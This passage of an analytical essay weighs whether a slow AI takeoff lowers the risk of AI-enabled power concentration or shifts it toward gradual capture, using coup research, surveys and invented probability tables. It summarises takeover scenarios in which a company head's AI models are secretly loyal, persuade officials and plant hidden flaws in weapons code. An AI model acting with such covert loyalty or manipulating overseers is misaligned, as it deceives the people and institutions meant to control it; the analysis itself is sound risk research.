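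Coups and erosion therefore increased together, which is evidence against the idea that a fixed number of power-seekers switch between the two. It doesn't rule out such switching in particular countries. Bermeo had already warned that governments sometimes relax sanctions on coup leaders they need as partners against terrorism. If weaker penalties brought some coups back, the penalties had probably been preventing them. But that wouldn't show that the deterred officers had been gathering power more slowly instead.

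### Rulers who traded coups for civil wars

*The Enemy Within* (Roessler 2011) gives clearer evidence that reducing one political risk can increase another. Roessler asked why rulers in sub-Saharan Africa exclude ethnic groups from government even though this may lead to civil war. He argues that the allies who helped a ruler take power share control of the army and police, so each faction could use its soldiers to remove the others, and none can credibly promise that it won't. A ruler who fears a coup therefore has a reason to expel his allies before they act.

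Expelling rivals from government makes a coup harder, because they lose their positions near the presidential palace. But they still have followers, grievances and sometimes weapons, so they may start a rebellion. To test this, Roessler combined an existing dataset on which ethnic groups hold power with new data on the ethnicity of people who plotted coups and rebellions.

Roessler found that ethnic exclusion replaced some of the risk of a coup with a risk of civil war. Rulers were significantly more likely to exclude their former co-conspirators than other groups in the government. In the first three years after a purge, the co-conspirators and members of their ethnic groups were sixteen times as likely to rebel as they had been when they shared power at the top. Stanford political scientist David Laitin wrote of Roessler's later book that presidents who must choose between the two dangers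 prefer a distant rebellion to a palace coup.

This is displacement in the strict sense, but the finding doesn't give an offset ratio. A sixteenfold increase could mean a rise from 0.1% to 1.6% or from 2% to 32%, and the ratio also depends on how far the risk of a coup fell. Rulers probably purge the allies they consider most dangerous. Some of those allies might have rebelled anyway, so the purge may have caused less of the increase than the comparison implies.

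For AI, the closest parallel is a safeguard that removes particular people from power. Suppose a government takes control of the leading laboratory because it suspects the founders of planning a coup. The founders lose access to the most advanced AI, but they resent the takeover and still have money and contacts, which they might use to gain political influence.

### How far the comparison with politics goes

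Nearly all of this evidence concerns control of national governments, and little of it covers executives who gain power through companies. It is most relevant to a slow takeoff in which a government already has a large share of the world's AI and economic output and a small group is trying to take over that government.

The evidence on democratic recoveries also comes from a time when rulers needed other people to carry out their orders. The V-Dem Institute attributes most recent recoveries to a combination of independent courts, honest elections, united opposition parties and mass protest. If AI replaces the officials and soldiers who might refuse to suppress opposition, past recovery rates will overstate the chance of recovery. But opposition groups might also use AI, which earlier resisters lacked, to expose corruption or coordinate their campaigns.

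Takeoff speed also differs from the barriers that Bermeo and Roessler describe, because aid sanctions and purges acted directly on people who wanted power, while a slower takeoff changes conditions for everyone. Their evidence is therefore more useful for judging how power-seekers respond to a safeguard than for estimating what happens if AI progress slows by itself.

In the political record, extra time seems to help people who already hold office, have majority support and have begun to weaken the institutions that could stop them. This is a narrower premise than the one in the substitution argument. The record gives less reason to think that extra time helps outsiders, or that it leads many people to seek power who would not have tried otherwise. A slow takeoff could therefore make gradual capture much more likely in a country with a dominant leader, but only slightly more likely in one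 where parties regularly replace each other.

### Laws and voluntary promises in 2026

Extra time helps those resisting concentrated power only if institutions use it. Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reports a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that asked foreign policy experts about the world in 2035. Only 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep pace with AI. Three-quarters expected companies and other non-state actors to gain leverage over governments, and the experts' main concerns included AI laboratories gaining power over their regulators.

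More than 70% thought that a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change. This weakens the view that a slow takeoff provides useful warnings about concentrated power. An accident has a date, victims and often an obvious cause, but gradual capture may have none of these, just as a series of changes to election law gives protesters no obvious moment to act. A long takeoff could therefore lead to strict rules against accidents while doing almost nothing about who controls AI.

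The survey doesn't show how much takeoff speed matters, because Brandt and Segal don't report separate answers for fast and slow progress. If institutions would fail to keep up at either speed, slowing down would not help resisters much. The respondents also disagreed about how widely AI will spread. Some 46% expected only a few actors to be able to develop the most advanced systems in 2035, while 54% expected dozens of countries and other actors to be able to.

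The European Union has the strongest binding powers over AI developers. Since August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This restrains companies but also strengthens the Commission, which is an executive body, though companies can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice. The act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, the systems most useful in a coup.

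European legislators also used some of the available time to postpone AI rules. The duties for high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). These systems include many used by police and courts, so the delay affects some of the rules most relevant to the abuse of state power. Companies and public bodies may need the time to prepare, but they can also become dependent on these systems before the duties take effect.

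A California law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, which could help expose a secret plan to seize power. But the law limits fines to $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company with billions in revenue.

In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six large technology companies signed a White House accord. According to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor with full access might detect misuse inside a company. But the companies can withdraw, and oversight would fall to someone Trump said he would name, not to a regulator that answers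 to Congress.

The accord doesn't give the president new legal powers over the companies. It could affect the balance of power only indirectly, by making legislators less willing to pass binding rules or by giving the companies regular private access to the White House. It also doesn't limit the government's own use of AI. Of the three measures, only the European one has penalties large enough to matter to a leading developer, and none reliably restrains a government that tries to use AI to keep itself in power.

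### What evidence would show whom time favors

Decisions that a powerful company or government opposed but obeyed would be a better sign of who is gaining from extra time than the number of AI laws, because incumbents can write laws that suit them. For example, a regulator might stop the leading developer from releasing a profitable system, or a court might forbid a president to use AI to monitor his opponents. If such decisions became more frequent as AI improved, resisters would probably be gaining from the extra time. If governments delayed the rules or ignored the rulings, incumbents would probably be gaining.

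Researchers could also measure how many months the AI available to auditors, legislators and opposition parties lags behind the AI that a company's executives use. This would require access to unreleased systems. If the lag shrank from twelve months to two during a long takeoff, that would be a reason to expect less capture.

Dependence is easier to test directly. Once a year, a government could ask a ministry to do a week's essential work with a different supplier's AI, or without AI. If the ministry found this harder every year, its supplier would be gaining leverage over it, whatever the terms of its contract. Officials could act on the result before a crisis, for example by keeping more human staff or paying for a second supplier.

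Over a longer period, the best evidence would come from countries where democracy is already declining. Researchers could compare governments that automate their police and civil service early with similar governments that do so late. If democracy no longer recovered within the usual four to six years in the countries that automated early, that would suggest that automation helps incumbents more than resisters. The comparison would have to account for each country's earlier decline, because a leader who already intends to stay in power has more reason to automate.

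## When the routes reinforce each other

A decisive lead and gradual capture may each make the other easier, or may be two stages of one path, although the substitution argument treats them as alternatives. Hadshar divides the dangers into seizures of power, concentrated wealth, and interference with people's ability to understand events, and she worries most about combinations. Someone who seizes a government or a leading company can more easily get rich and control information. Wealth buys influence that helps with a later seizure, and a confused public is less able to resist a seizure or the concentration of wealth.

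### Complements, substitutes and stages

Two routes are *complements* if a change that makes one less likely also makes the other less likely, and *substitutes* if it makes the other more likely. The table uses the original invented example and changes only the chance of gradual capture in a slow takeoff. In each sum, the first figure is the lead-based risk and the second is the risk of gradual capture.

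| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff | Offset ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | 20% + 5% = 25% | 4% + 18% = 22% | 0.81 |
| Unrelated routes | 20% + 5% = 25% | 4% + 5% = 9% | 0 |
| Complements | 20% + 5% = 25% | 4% + 2% = 6% | −0.19 |

If the routes reinforce each other, a slow takeoff lowers the total risk by 19 points and the risk from the lead-based route by 16. Someone studying only decisive leads would then underestimate how much takeoff speed matters.

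Stages differ from separate routes because a path that needs two stages happens only if both do. If the first has a 50% chance and the second follows it 20% of the time, the path has a 10% chance. Preventing either stage blocks the path. A forecaster who lists the stages as separate routes and adds up their risks will count the same danger twice.

### Erosion that prepares a coup

In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on the subject, explains how AI could complete the kind of erosion Bermeo describes. Political scientists call the result an executive coup once no effective check on the leader remains. American soldiers today are loyal to the Constitution and would give little help to a president who wanted to break the law, but he would not need their help if he could replace them with robots built to obey him.

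The president would first have to get those robots approved over strong objections, which would be easier after years of weakening the people who object. Davidson thinks the rulers of countries such as China and Russia have already completed at least half of the steps.

Gradual control of information could also prepare the way for a sudden seizure of power. Davidson cites Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers mainly want to end up on the winning side, so plotters succeed by convincing the army that everyone else has already accepted the new regime. A small part of the army may be enough to do this. Hadshar notes that 60 troops overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967. A group that already controlled what officers read and heard could create the same impression with a small force of drones.

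Suppose a country's checks on power have a 30% chance of eroding badly, and the chance of a successful coup is 40% if they do and 5% if they stay healthy. The overall chance of a successful coup is then 15.5%. Halving the chance of erosion lowers the chance of a successful coup to about 10%, even if nobody does anything else to prevent coups.

This kind of reinforcement strengthens the substitution argument. A slow takeoff gives a leader years to weaken the courts and automate the army, neither of which requires a decisive lead. Gradual capture and coups of this kind reinforce each other, but together they could still substitute for the lead-based route. Neither Davidson nor Hadshar makes this point, but it follows from the definition of the offset ratio, which includes the rise in risk from all other routes. Only reinforcement between the lead-based route and the others weakens the substitution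 argument.

### Leads that take years to use

An actor can gain a lead in months and still need years to turn it into control. Davidson thinks a leader with exclusive access to the best AI would most obviously ask it for political and technical advice on getting loyal systems into the government and the army.

A company would find this harder than a president would, because it would have to hide the loyalty, and someone might discover it years later with a better test. Davidson also doubts that a company's general-purpose model would control weapons directly. The model would instead have to help design hundreds of specialised military systems that all remained under the company's control, while the army and its contractors checked the designs. These obstacles could give others time to respond even after a fast takeoff.

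Davidson doubts that the United States would use a lead in AI to dominate the world completely while power at home remained divided. American companies would compete to sell AI abroad, which would keep prices down, and many influential Americans would not want to dominate friendly countries. A dictator, however, could force the companies to charge far more and run foreign policy entirely for his own country's benefit.

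To dominate the world, a small group might therefore need one country to gain a decisive lead and then need to capture that country. Suppose the chance of such a lead is 60% in a fast takeoff and 20% in a slow one. Suppose the chance of the group then capturing the country is 10% in a fast takeoff and 25% in a slow one, because a slow takeoff gives the group more time. The chance of both happening is 6% in a fast takeoff and 5% in a slow one.

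The risk here barely depends on takeoff speed, even though there is only one route. So finding similar total risk at both speeds would not show that one route replaces another. If routes did replace each other, blocking one might achieve little, whereas here, halving the chance of either stage of the route would halve the risk.

### A common cause

Automating most labour could make every route easier. Rich people could run large projects without large staffs, coup plotters would need fewer soldiers, and a leading country could grow without waiting for more workers.

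Automation could also make a sudden seizure of power last. Davidson mentions a military coup in Ghana after which discontent was so widespread that the soldiers handed power back to a more democratic government. The soldiers needed other parts of society to cooperate for the country to function. With sufficiently powerful AI, they could have replaced the people who refused.

Routes with a common cause can be complements under one policy and substitutes under another. A policy that preserved workers' bargaining power would make both early seizures and gradual capture less likely. A safeguard that only blocked early seizures would leave the common cause in place, so gradual capture might follow in many of the cases where the safeguard worked. In the earlier example of correlated routes, half of the blocked risk returned in this way.

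### Is the Apex story fast or slow?

Hadshar's story about Apex, a fictional company whose software comes to steer American AI policy, combines a lead, automation and slow erosion. By 2035 the executives of Apex and its merger partner could seize the council and dictate terms to other countries, but they don't need to.

Hadshar doesn't say which steps depend on speed, so the right-hand column is an interpretation.

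| Step in the story | How it depends on speed |
|---|---|
| In 2029, Apex automates AI research and rivals follow within months | Capabilities must grow fast, or a few months' lead would be worth little |
| The government merges American AI development, and Apex gets three of nine council seats | Fear of China is the main cause, but rapid progress adds urgency |
| By 2032, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue and unemployment is rising | Depends on how fast AI spreads through the economy |
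| The council's forecasts lead the president to drop his opposition to a merger | Needs time for the government to become dependent, and a capability gap that hides the bias |
| By 2035, the US economy has tripled while others have stagnated | Needs growth of about 20% a year from 2029 |
| Executives' systems draft and evaluate most of the council's proposals | Needs years of growing influence |

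If the intelligence explosion of 2029 had taken ten years, Apex's lead of a few months would hardly have mattered, and the president could have gotten a second opinion on the council's forecasts. But if Apex had pulled much further ahead in 2029, it would not have needed the council. The scenario is most plausible at an intermediate speed, which was also the most dangerous speed in the earlier example.

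Calling the whole story "fast" or "slow" leaves out much of what matters, because the capability takeoff seems to be fast but the seizure of power is gradual. Christiano's economic measure cannot classify the takeoff by 2035, because world output has not yet doubled. If the United States starts with a quarter of world output and triples its own output in six years while the rest of the world stands still, world output grows by only half.

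Forecasters could easily overlook a story like this. They might leave it out of their estimates of the risk from decisive leads because Apex's rivals are close behind, and out of their estimates of gradual capture because it begins with an intelligence explosion.

Even if they include it, the label they choose affects the offset ratio. Suppose, in the original example, that cases started by a modest lead account for 3 of the 5 percentage points of gradual capture risk in a fast takeoff and 9 of the 18 in a slow one. If a forecaster moves these cases to the lead-based route, that route's risk falls from 23% in a fast takeoff to 13% in a slow one, while the risk of gradual capture rises from 2% to 9%. The offset ratio drops from 0.81 to 0.7, but total risk is still 25% in a fast takeoff and 22% in a slow one. The difference in total risk is therefore more reliable than the ratio when routes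 overlap.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, makes a related distinction between two ways AI could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. In the *decisive* type, the cause is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI with harmful goals. In the *accumulative* type, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

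She illustrates the accumulative type with a scenario set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and surveillance and fake content have destroyed much of people's trust in institutions. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments are too distrusted and too busy at home to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The attack is so destructive because society has already lost much of its ability to recover.

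The idea of weakened resilience also applies to political power. Obedient judges, distrusted newspapers and an automated police force might each seem tolerable until a president uses a war as an excuse to cancel an election. Such a process ends suddenly, so "accumulative" does not mean "gradual capture". It doesn't mean "slow takeoff" either, since the damage could build up in the years after a fast takeoff.

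The comparison is weakest on the outcome. Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in general collapse, but power concentrates only if somebody remains in control. A blackout that brought down a government might also shut down the data centres that an oligarch relied on. In her scenario the richest 0.1% own over 70% of the world's wealth, but this inequality is one of the strains that lead to the collapse.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists power concentration and mass unemployment among "accumulative systemic risks". That description fits gradual capture better than a quick coup.

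Jedlička also faults Kasirzadeh's scenario for leaving out feedback that slows the danger. Kasirzadeh's model allows for temporary recoveries, but the overall trend is towards greater fragility. For example, when citizens resist surveillance, governments respond with more of it. Real political systems often do better, as in the recoveries recorded by the V-Dem Institute. If people can repair institutions between shocks, a longer takeoff gives them more opportunities to do so, and damage need not keep accumulating.

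### Does fast progress also help gradual capture?

Rapid change could make both gradual capture and decisive leads easier to achieve. Hadshar argues that if events move too fast for people to follow, those with the best AI and the most computing power may be the only ones who understand what is going on. If this effect is large enough, a slow takeoff lowers both risks, as in the bottom row of the first table, so the substitution argument fails.

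It is unclear how much slower progress would have to be. In her interview on 80,000 Hours, Hadshar says she would expect institutions to respond in time if change continued at today's pace, but she doesn't find that pace plausible, even without a big intelligence explosion. A ten-year takeoff could prevent a decisive lead and still be too fast for courts and legislatures.

A slower takeoff spreads the risk over more years, so the yearly risk has to fall a long way before the total does. Suppose a one-year takeoff carries a 5% risk of gradual capture. A ten-year takeoff carries less total risk only if the yearly risk falls below about 0.5%. If better public understanding cuts the yearly risk only to 2%, the total over ten years is about 18%.

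Hadshar thinks control of information may matter more in slower worlds, because people need time to turn that control into significant power. Her arguments about confusion and time therefore point in opposite directions, and she doesn't estimate which effect is larger.

Gradual change can also be hard to notice. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that when harms from everyday AI use build up over many interactions, and no single event clearly breaks a rule, they are difficult to recognise and trace to a cause. The paper is about AI's effects on users, not political power, but Bermeo described the same difficulty with elected leaders who weaken one institution at a time. Hadshar worries that even elites won't be able to tell ordinary corruption from a change that will permanently take away their power. Slowing AI down helps people who can't keep up with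 events, but it may not help those who see only a series of small changes.

Even a fully informed public would lose bargaining power as AI replaced workers. Hadshar's interviewer, drawing on a blog post by Anton Leicht, suggests democratic values might hold at first and then fade. A generation later, leaders might wonder why they should still listen to people who contribute nothing to the economy. Hadshar agrees this is a worry in slower scenarios.

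The loss of bargaining power means that a slow takeoff is not safe, but it supports the substitution argument only if it is more dangerous in a slow takeoff than in a fast one. Fading values don't obviously meet that condition, because a generation will also pass after a fast takeoff.

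## Do the routes offset each other in the estimates we have?

Gradual capture might cancel a little of the benefit of a slower takeoff, nearly all of it, or more than all of it. Few writers say which they expect. Most give only a probability for one route or a remark about how speed affects it, so readers have to infer the rest.

### Three views of takeoff speed

In the original invented example, the lead-based risk is 20% in a fast takeoff and 4% in a slow one, and the risk of gradual capture in a fast takeoff is 5%. With those numbers fixed, the three views differ only on the risk of gradual capture in a slow takeoff.

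| View | Gradual capture in a slow takeoff | Total if fast | Total if slow | Offset ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed matters a great deal | 8% | 25% | 12% | 0.19 |
| Speed mainly changes the route | 21% | 25% | 25% | 1 |
| Slower is worse | 25% | 25% | 29% | 1.25 |

Davidson comes closest to the first view. In a July 2025 interview in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, he says he would see no risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States within five years if automated AI research couldn't set off an intelligence explosion. He also thinks a coup is much harder with many AI projects, because people from several companies would have to agree to seize power together.

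Both remarks are about coups, and Davidson doesn't compare the total risk of a fast takeoff with that of a slow one. He also thinks that AI no better than today's could worsen democratic backsliding through surveillance and censorship. So what he says about coups implies the first view, but he might not accept it for every route.

Hadshar is closer to the view that a slower takeoff only changes how power becomes concentrated. She told 80,000 Hours that even without a massive intelligence explosion, she expects capability gaps that, together with delays in deployment, would leave a fairly small set of actors with much larger AI workforces than everyone else. She expects them to compete mainly by softer methods, such as turning the public against their opponents or making deals with other powerful organisations.

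The gaps she mentions could make total risk less sensitive to speed without any substitution between routes. If large gaps persist in a slow takeoff, the lead-based risk might fall only from 20% to 15%. If the risk of gradual capture then rose from 5% to 6%, the offset ratio would be only 0.2, but total risk would fall only from 25% to 21%. Her expectation of softer methods better supports the idea that the route changes, though she never says that the total would stay the same.

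None of the writers discussed so far claims that a slower takeoff is more dangerous overall. Some of their arguments give this third view some support, such as Hadshar's worry that democratic values could fade over a generation. Anyone who holds it would have to think that the extra years help incumbents enough to outweigh the reduction in decisive leads.

### Davidson's estimate for the United States

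On AXRP, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, without specifying a period, and called the figure "very made up". He started from developments he considers likely, such as a few companies building superintelligent AI and their chief executives wanting somewhat more power. He was less sure that an executive would create a secret loyalty, or that it would carry over into military systems. If two such steps have a 40% chance each, both happen 16% of the time, which he treated as roughly 10%.

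While explaining this, he wondered whether the figure should be higher, because a coup could come from a company or from the president, and the two chances might add up. Two independent routes with a 16% chance each would give 29%. The same reasoning can therefore support anything from 10% to nearly 30%. That range is much wider than the gap between 25% and 22% in the original example.

In the July 2025 interview, Davidson again guessed 10%, this time for the next 30 years. He put the risk at around 2% if existing political trends continued without AI. The 2% is not his estimate for a slow takeoff, because a slow takeoff also leads to advanced AI.

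We also can't spread the 10% evenly over the 30 years, which would put about 1.7 percentage points in the first five. Davidson expects the danger to arise and be resolved within about four years, perhaps without an election in between. He thinks the risk could almost disappear afterwards if the AI systems that run the government and the army are built to preserve the balance of power.

### The head of a company as dictator

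In the AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a scenario that Alex Kastner wrote in October 2025, members of the project's team put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%. They give no end date and assume that AI systems don't take over. The range would be higher if it included small groups as well as individuals.

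In the scenario, the head of a company called OpenBrain has his AI make its successors secretly loyal to him. This happens in August 2027. A government committee later takes over the company's decisions, but it relies on models that are already loyal to him. These models persuade officials to merge rival American projects into his, and they leave hidden flaws in the code for autonomous weapons. A politician close to him wins the 2028 presidential election. The OpenBrain head could then attempt a coup, but he instead replaces the president's advisers one by one.

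OpenBrain is only three to six months ahead of its American rivals, but progress is so fast that this lead is enough. The seizure of power is still gradual, so this scenario is as hard to assign to a single route as the Apex story.

Kastner writes that the core dynamics should carry over to other takeoff speeds. But he says such a takeover would be harder if several teams stayed close together, and less likely if making AI safe required a government-coordinated slowdown, because officials would then be watching the companies. These remarks suggest that this route is less dangerous in at least some slow takeoffs, but not how much less. In a coordinated slowdown, the protection comes more from oversight than from the extra time.

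One reader's comment on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* is more sceptical. It argues, with low confidence, that subtle manipulation by a secretly loyal AI would raise the odds of such a dictatorship by a factor of about ten at most, and that the odds without it are very small. If the chance started at 0.1%, a tenfold increase would make it about 1%, below the bottom of the team's range.

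The condition that AI systems don't take over can also distort a comparison of takeoff speeds. Suppose a chief executive has a 15% chance of becoming dictator at either speed if AI systems don't take over first. If the chance of an AI takeover is 40% in a fast takeoff and 10% in a slow one, the executive's overall chance is 9% in the fast takeoff and 13.5% in the slow one. The overall chance is higher in the slow takeoff only because AI systems are less likely to take over first, since seizing power is no easier for the executive.

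### What surveys measure

Surveys of AI safety researchers tend to ask about broader outcomes. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit for leaders in the field gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Those outcomes could include AI takeovers and a general loss of human influence, so the 25% figure is not an estimate of the risk of concentrated power among humans.

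Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted the field to put more effort into preventing human takeovers that use AI. But people can think a danger is neglected without thinking it is likely. One critic objected that the organisers had invited many people who already shared this concern and had circulated memos about it. The survey compared people who expected AGI sooner with people who expected it later, but had no question about how fast AI would improve after AGI.

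The Council on Foreign Relations survey asked how many actors will be able to build the most advanced, or frontier, AI, which is a narrower question than how concentrated power will be. Respondents placed a slider between two or three capable actors at one end and dozens at the other, according to Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, and 46% expected the ability to stay concentrated. The survey drew 362 responses between April and June 2026.

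That 46% is a share of experts, not a probability that any of them gave. Only 10% put the slider near the middle. Brandt and Segal suggest that one camp expects better AI to keep requiring more computing power, while the other expects breakthroughs to make better AI cheaper. Among respondents aged 35 to 49, 61% expected concentration, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over.

Neither camp was predicting who would hold political power. Even if only three companies could build frontier AI, they might be under strict democratic control, and if dozens of countries could build it, each might be run by a dictator. However, 43% of the survey's respondents thought a binding international treaty would concentrate the ability to build AI. A takeoff slowed by a treaty might therefore have fewer developers than one that is slow because research is hard.

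### A simulation that produces autocracy at every speed

The highest estimate comes from someone who posted a simulation on an online forum and puts the chance of stable autocracy within 20 years at 55% to 65%. Stable autocracy here means that ten or fewer organisations control more than 60% of global economic power and that voters can't reverse this by ordinary democratic means.

The percentage is the author's own judgment, while the model produces dates. In the model, the leading AI companies' share of power reaches 60% in about 2031, 2038 or 2041, depending on how quickly AI displaces workers. A slower spread of AI through the economy delays this but doesn't prevent it, which seems to support the view that speed makes little difference.

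But the result depends on an assumption about politics. In the model, public anger leads to new laws, and the companies' growing influence then makes those laws almost useless. The author bases the growth of that influence on recent lobbying, including a sevenfold rise in OpenAI's spending in one year, and admits that this is the least well-supported part of the model. A small budget can't keep growing at that rate for long. If influence grew more slowly, a ten-year delay might give legislators enough time to act, and takeoff speed would matter a great deal.

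### Why these numbers do not give an offset ratio

No published estimate gives separate figures for fast and slow takeoffs or covers all the routes, so these estimates don't provide the probabilities needed to calculate an offset ratio.

| Who gave the estimate | Figure | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 10% | AI-enabled coup in the United States | 30 years |
| AI Futures Project | 2% to 20% | A company head becomes dictator, if AI systems don't take over | Not given |
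| Kokotajlo | 30% or more | One project or AI could gain a decisive lead in a soft takeoff | Not given |
| AI safety leaders | 25% (median) | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment | Before 2100 |
| Foreign policy experts | 46% of respondents | Ability to build frontier AI stays concentrated | 2035 |
| Author of the simulation | 55% to 65% | Stable autocracy | 20 years |

We can learn very little about the effect of takeoff speed from a single overall probability. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of a coup and thinks fast and slow takeoffs are equally likely. She might believe the risk is 18% in a fast takeoff and 2% in a slow one, 10% in both, or 6% in a fast takeoff and 14% in a slow one. All three pairs average 10%, so we can't tell from her published figure which she believes.

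Combining Kokotajlo's figure for the lead-based route with Davidson's for coups would not fill the gaps, because any ratio between them would mostly reflect differences in what each person meant. Kokotajlo estimated how often an actor *could* dominate the world if it chose to, while Davidson estimated how often someone would actually seize power in one country. The two events also overlap, because a coup may depend on a lead.

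Short forecasts also make speed seem more important than it is. In Davidson's illustration of the five-year risk, AI systems take over AI research after three years, a few people control superintelligent AI after four, and they use it to take power after five. In a slow takeoff, the same events might take fifteen years, so a five-year forecast would miss them. Someone could therefore agree with Davidson about the next five years and still believe that the routes almost completely offset each other over thirty.

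### Evidence on speed in late 2026

In late 2026, AI is progressing quickly but not clearly accelerating. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to the index's September 2026 update. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The exact share is uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. The company found no sustained twofold acceleration.

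These figures fit a slow takeoff, but they also fit the period just before a fast one. A 26% share is well short of Bostrom's crossover, where AI systems start to do most of the work of improving themselves. In a paper covered by the Brazilian magazine Exame in September 2026, more than 20 researchers cite tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. In Davidson's illustration, AI systems take over AI research at about the same time.

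Suppose a forecaster lowers her probability of a fast takeoff from 50% to 30% because progress has been steady. With the invented numbers for the first view, her estimate of total risk falls from 18.5% to 15.9%. Under the second view it stays at 25%, and under the third it rises from 27% to 27.8%. How the same evidence changes her estimate therefore depends on how much the routes offset each other, which nobody has estimated.

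### Equal probability is not equal harm

Even if a fast and a slow takeoff were equally likely to end in concentrated power, one could do much more harm than the other, for example by leaving power with a smaller group. Davidson told The Cognitive Revolution that rule by ten people would be better than rule by one, although he considers even rule by a hundred pretty bad. A larger group would bring more moral perspectives and more room for compromise, and he thinks its members would be somewhat less likely to be psychopaths.

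Takeoff speed could affect the size of that group. According to Hadshar, power grabs inside organisations and large gaps in capability could leave a handful of people in control. In less extreme scenarios, a fairly broad set of organisations would make the important decisions, although elections would no longer matter much. If a slow takeoff keeps capability gaps small, it might lead to this milder outcome as often as a fast takeoff leads to rule by a few people.

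Some outcomes are also easier to reverse than others. Gradual capture that relies on weaker AI may be reversible for a time, because the rulers still depend on soldiers and workers who can refuse to cooperate. If the takeoff continues until the rulers no longer need them, a capture that people could have reversed in its early years may become permanent.

The harm also depends on whether power concentrates in one country or across the world. On AXRP, Davidson distinguishes the suffering of people under a dictatorship from the dictatorship's effect on who controls humanity's long-term future, including resources in space. A dictator in a weak country would be a disaster for the people he ruled, but he might have little effect on that future unless he made a deal with a stronger country that let him keep power permanently.

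Davidson describes one scenario in which the United States stays democratic and leaves other countries alone while China uses AI to make its dictatorship permanent, which he calls a permanent loss for the world. In another, the United States gets so far ahead that it arranges coups elsewhere, for example by selling India AI systems that are secretly loyal to American interests. A large lead can therefore spread concentrated power across borders, while gradual capture without a lead may stay within one country.

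Who rules also matters. Davidson expects company heads who seized power to be more competent than heads of state, and he thinks a ruler who let many different ideologies flourish would be much better than one who imposed a single vision. Hadshar thinks the public could end up with a comfortable welfare state or mass starvation. In Kastner's scenario people enjoy peace and new medicine, but he warns that a similar dictatorship could commit genocide.

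We can include differences in harm by weighting each probability. Suppose permanent rule of the world by one person counts as 100 units of harm. A permanent gradual capture counts as 80, because more people share power, and half of all gradual captures end early enough to do little damage. The average for gradual capture is then 40. Using the second view from the first table, in which total risk is 25% at both speeds:

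expected harm if fast = 20% × 100 + 5% × 40 = 22

expected harm if slow = 4% × 100 + 21% × 40 = 12.4

The changes in probability offset each other completely, but a slow takeoff causes little more than half as much expected harm as a fast one. Weighted by harm, the offset ratio is 0.4 instead of 1. This result depends heavily on how often people reverse gradual capture. If they never did, the average harm from gradual capture would be 80, and total expected harm would be 24 for a fast takeoff and 20.8 for a slow one.

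## What follows for research and policy

Takeoff speed can determine how best to reduce the risk of concentrated power even if it barely changes the size of that risk. In the original invented example, total risk is 22.6% if the chance of a fast takeoff is 20%, and 24.4% if that chance is 80%. Suppose a foundation can afford to halve either the lead-based risk or the risk of gradual capture, but not both.

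| | Fast takeoff has a 20% chance | Fast takeoff has an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Points saved by halving the lead-based risk | 3.6 | 8.4 |
| Points saved by halving gradual capture | 7.7 | 3.8 |

Targeting gradual capture saves more than twice as much as targeting the lead-based route in the left column, but less than half as much in the right column. The two choices are equally good when the chance of a fast takeoff is 48%.

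Research on takeoff speed could therefore help the foundation a good deal even if it hardly changes the foundation's estimate of the danger. Suppose its staff think 20% and 80% are equally likely to be the right figure. If they have to choose now, their best option is to spend the money on halving the lead-based risk, which removes 6 points of risk on average. If they can learn the right figure first, they can remove either 7.7 or 8.4 points, an average of about 8, which is about 2 points, or a third, more than if they choose now.

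This assumes that the same money works equally well against both routes. If it could halve the lead-based risk but cut the risk of gradual capture by only a tenth, the lead-based route would be the better target at any takeoff speed. Even if a slow takeoff were certain, targeting the lead-based route would reduce risk by 2 points, compared with 1.8 for targeting gradual capture. The foundation's choice would no longer depend on takeoff speed, so the foundation would learn more from studying what works against gradual capture than from studying takeoff speed.

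Few people have studied that. Hadshar knew of a few dozen people working on AI-enabled power concentration and, as of September 2025, one public grant programme, worth $4 million. Forecasters could also give separate estimates for each route in a fast and a slow takeoff, because the foundation can't tell from a single total which route to work on.

### Pushing for a slow takeoff while preparing for a fast one

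Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project, recommended pushing towards a slow takeoff but focusing current safety research on a fast one. They were considering the danger from AI systems rather than from human rulers. In a slow takeoff, researchers would know what kind of AI they were dealing with, and public concern might match or exceed concern about climate change. This could bring perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as before.

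A slow takeoff is safer because it leaves more time for research, but extra work today matters more if takeoff is fast. Suppose a fast takeoff leaves time for 10 research projects and a slow one for 1,000. One more project increases the total by 10% in the fast takeoff and by 0.1% in the slow one. If every doubling of research helps equally, the extra project does about 100 times as much good in the fast takeoff.

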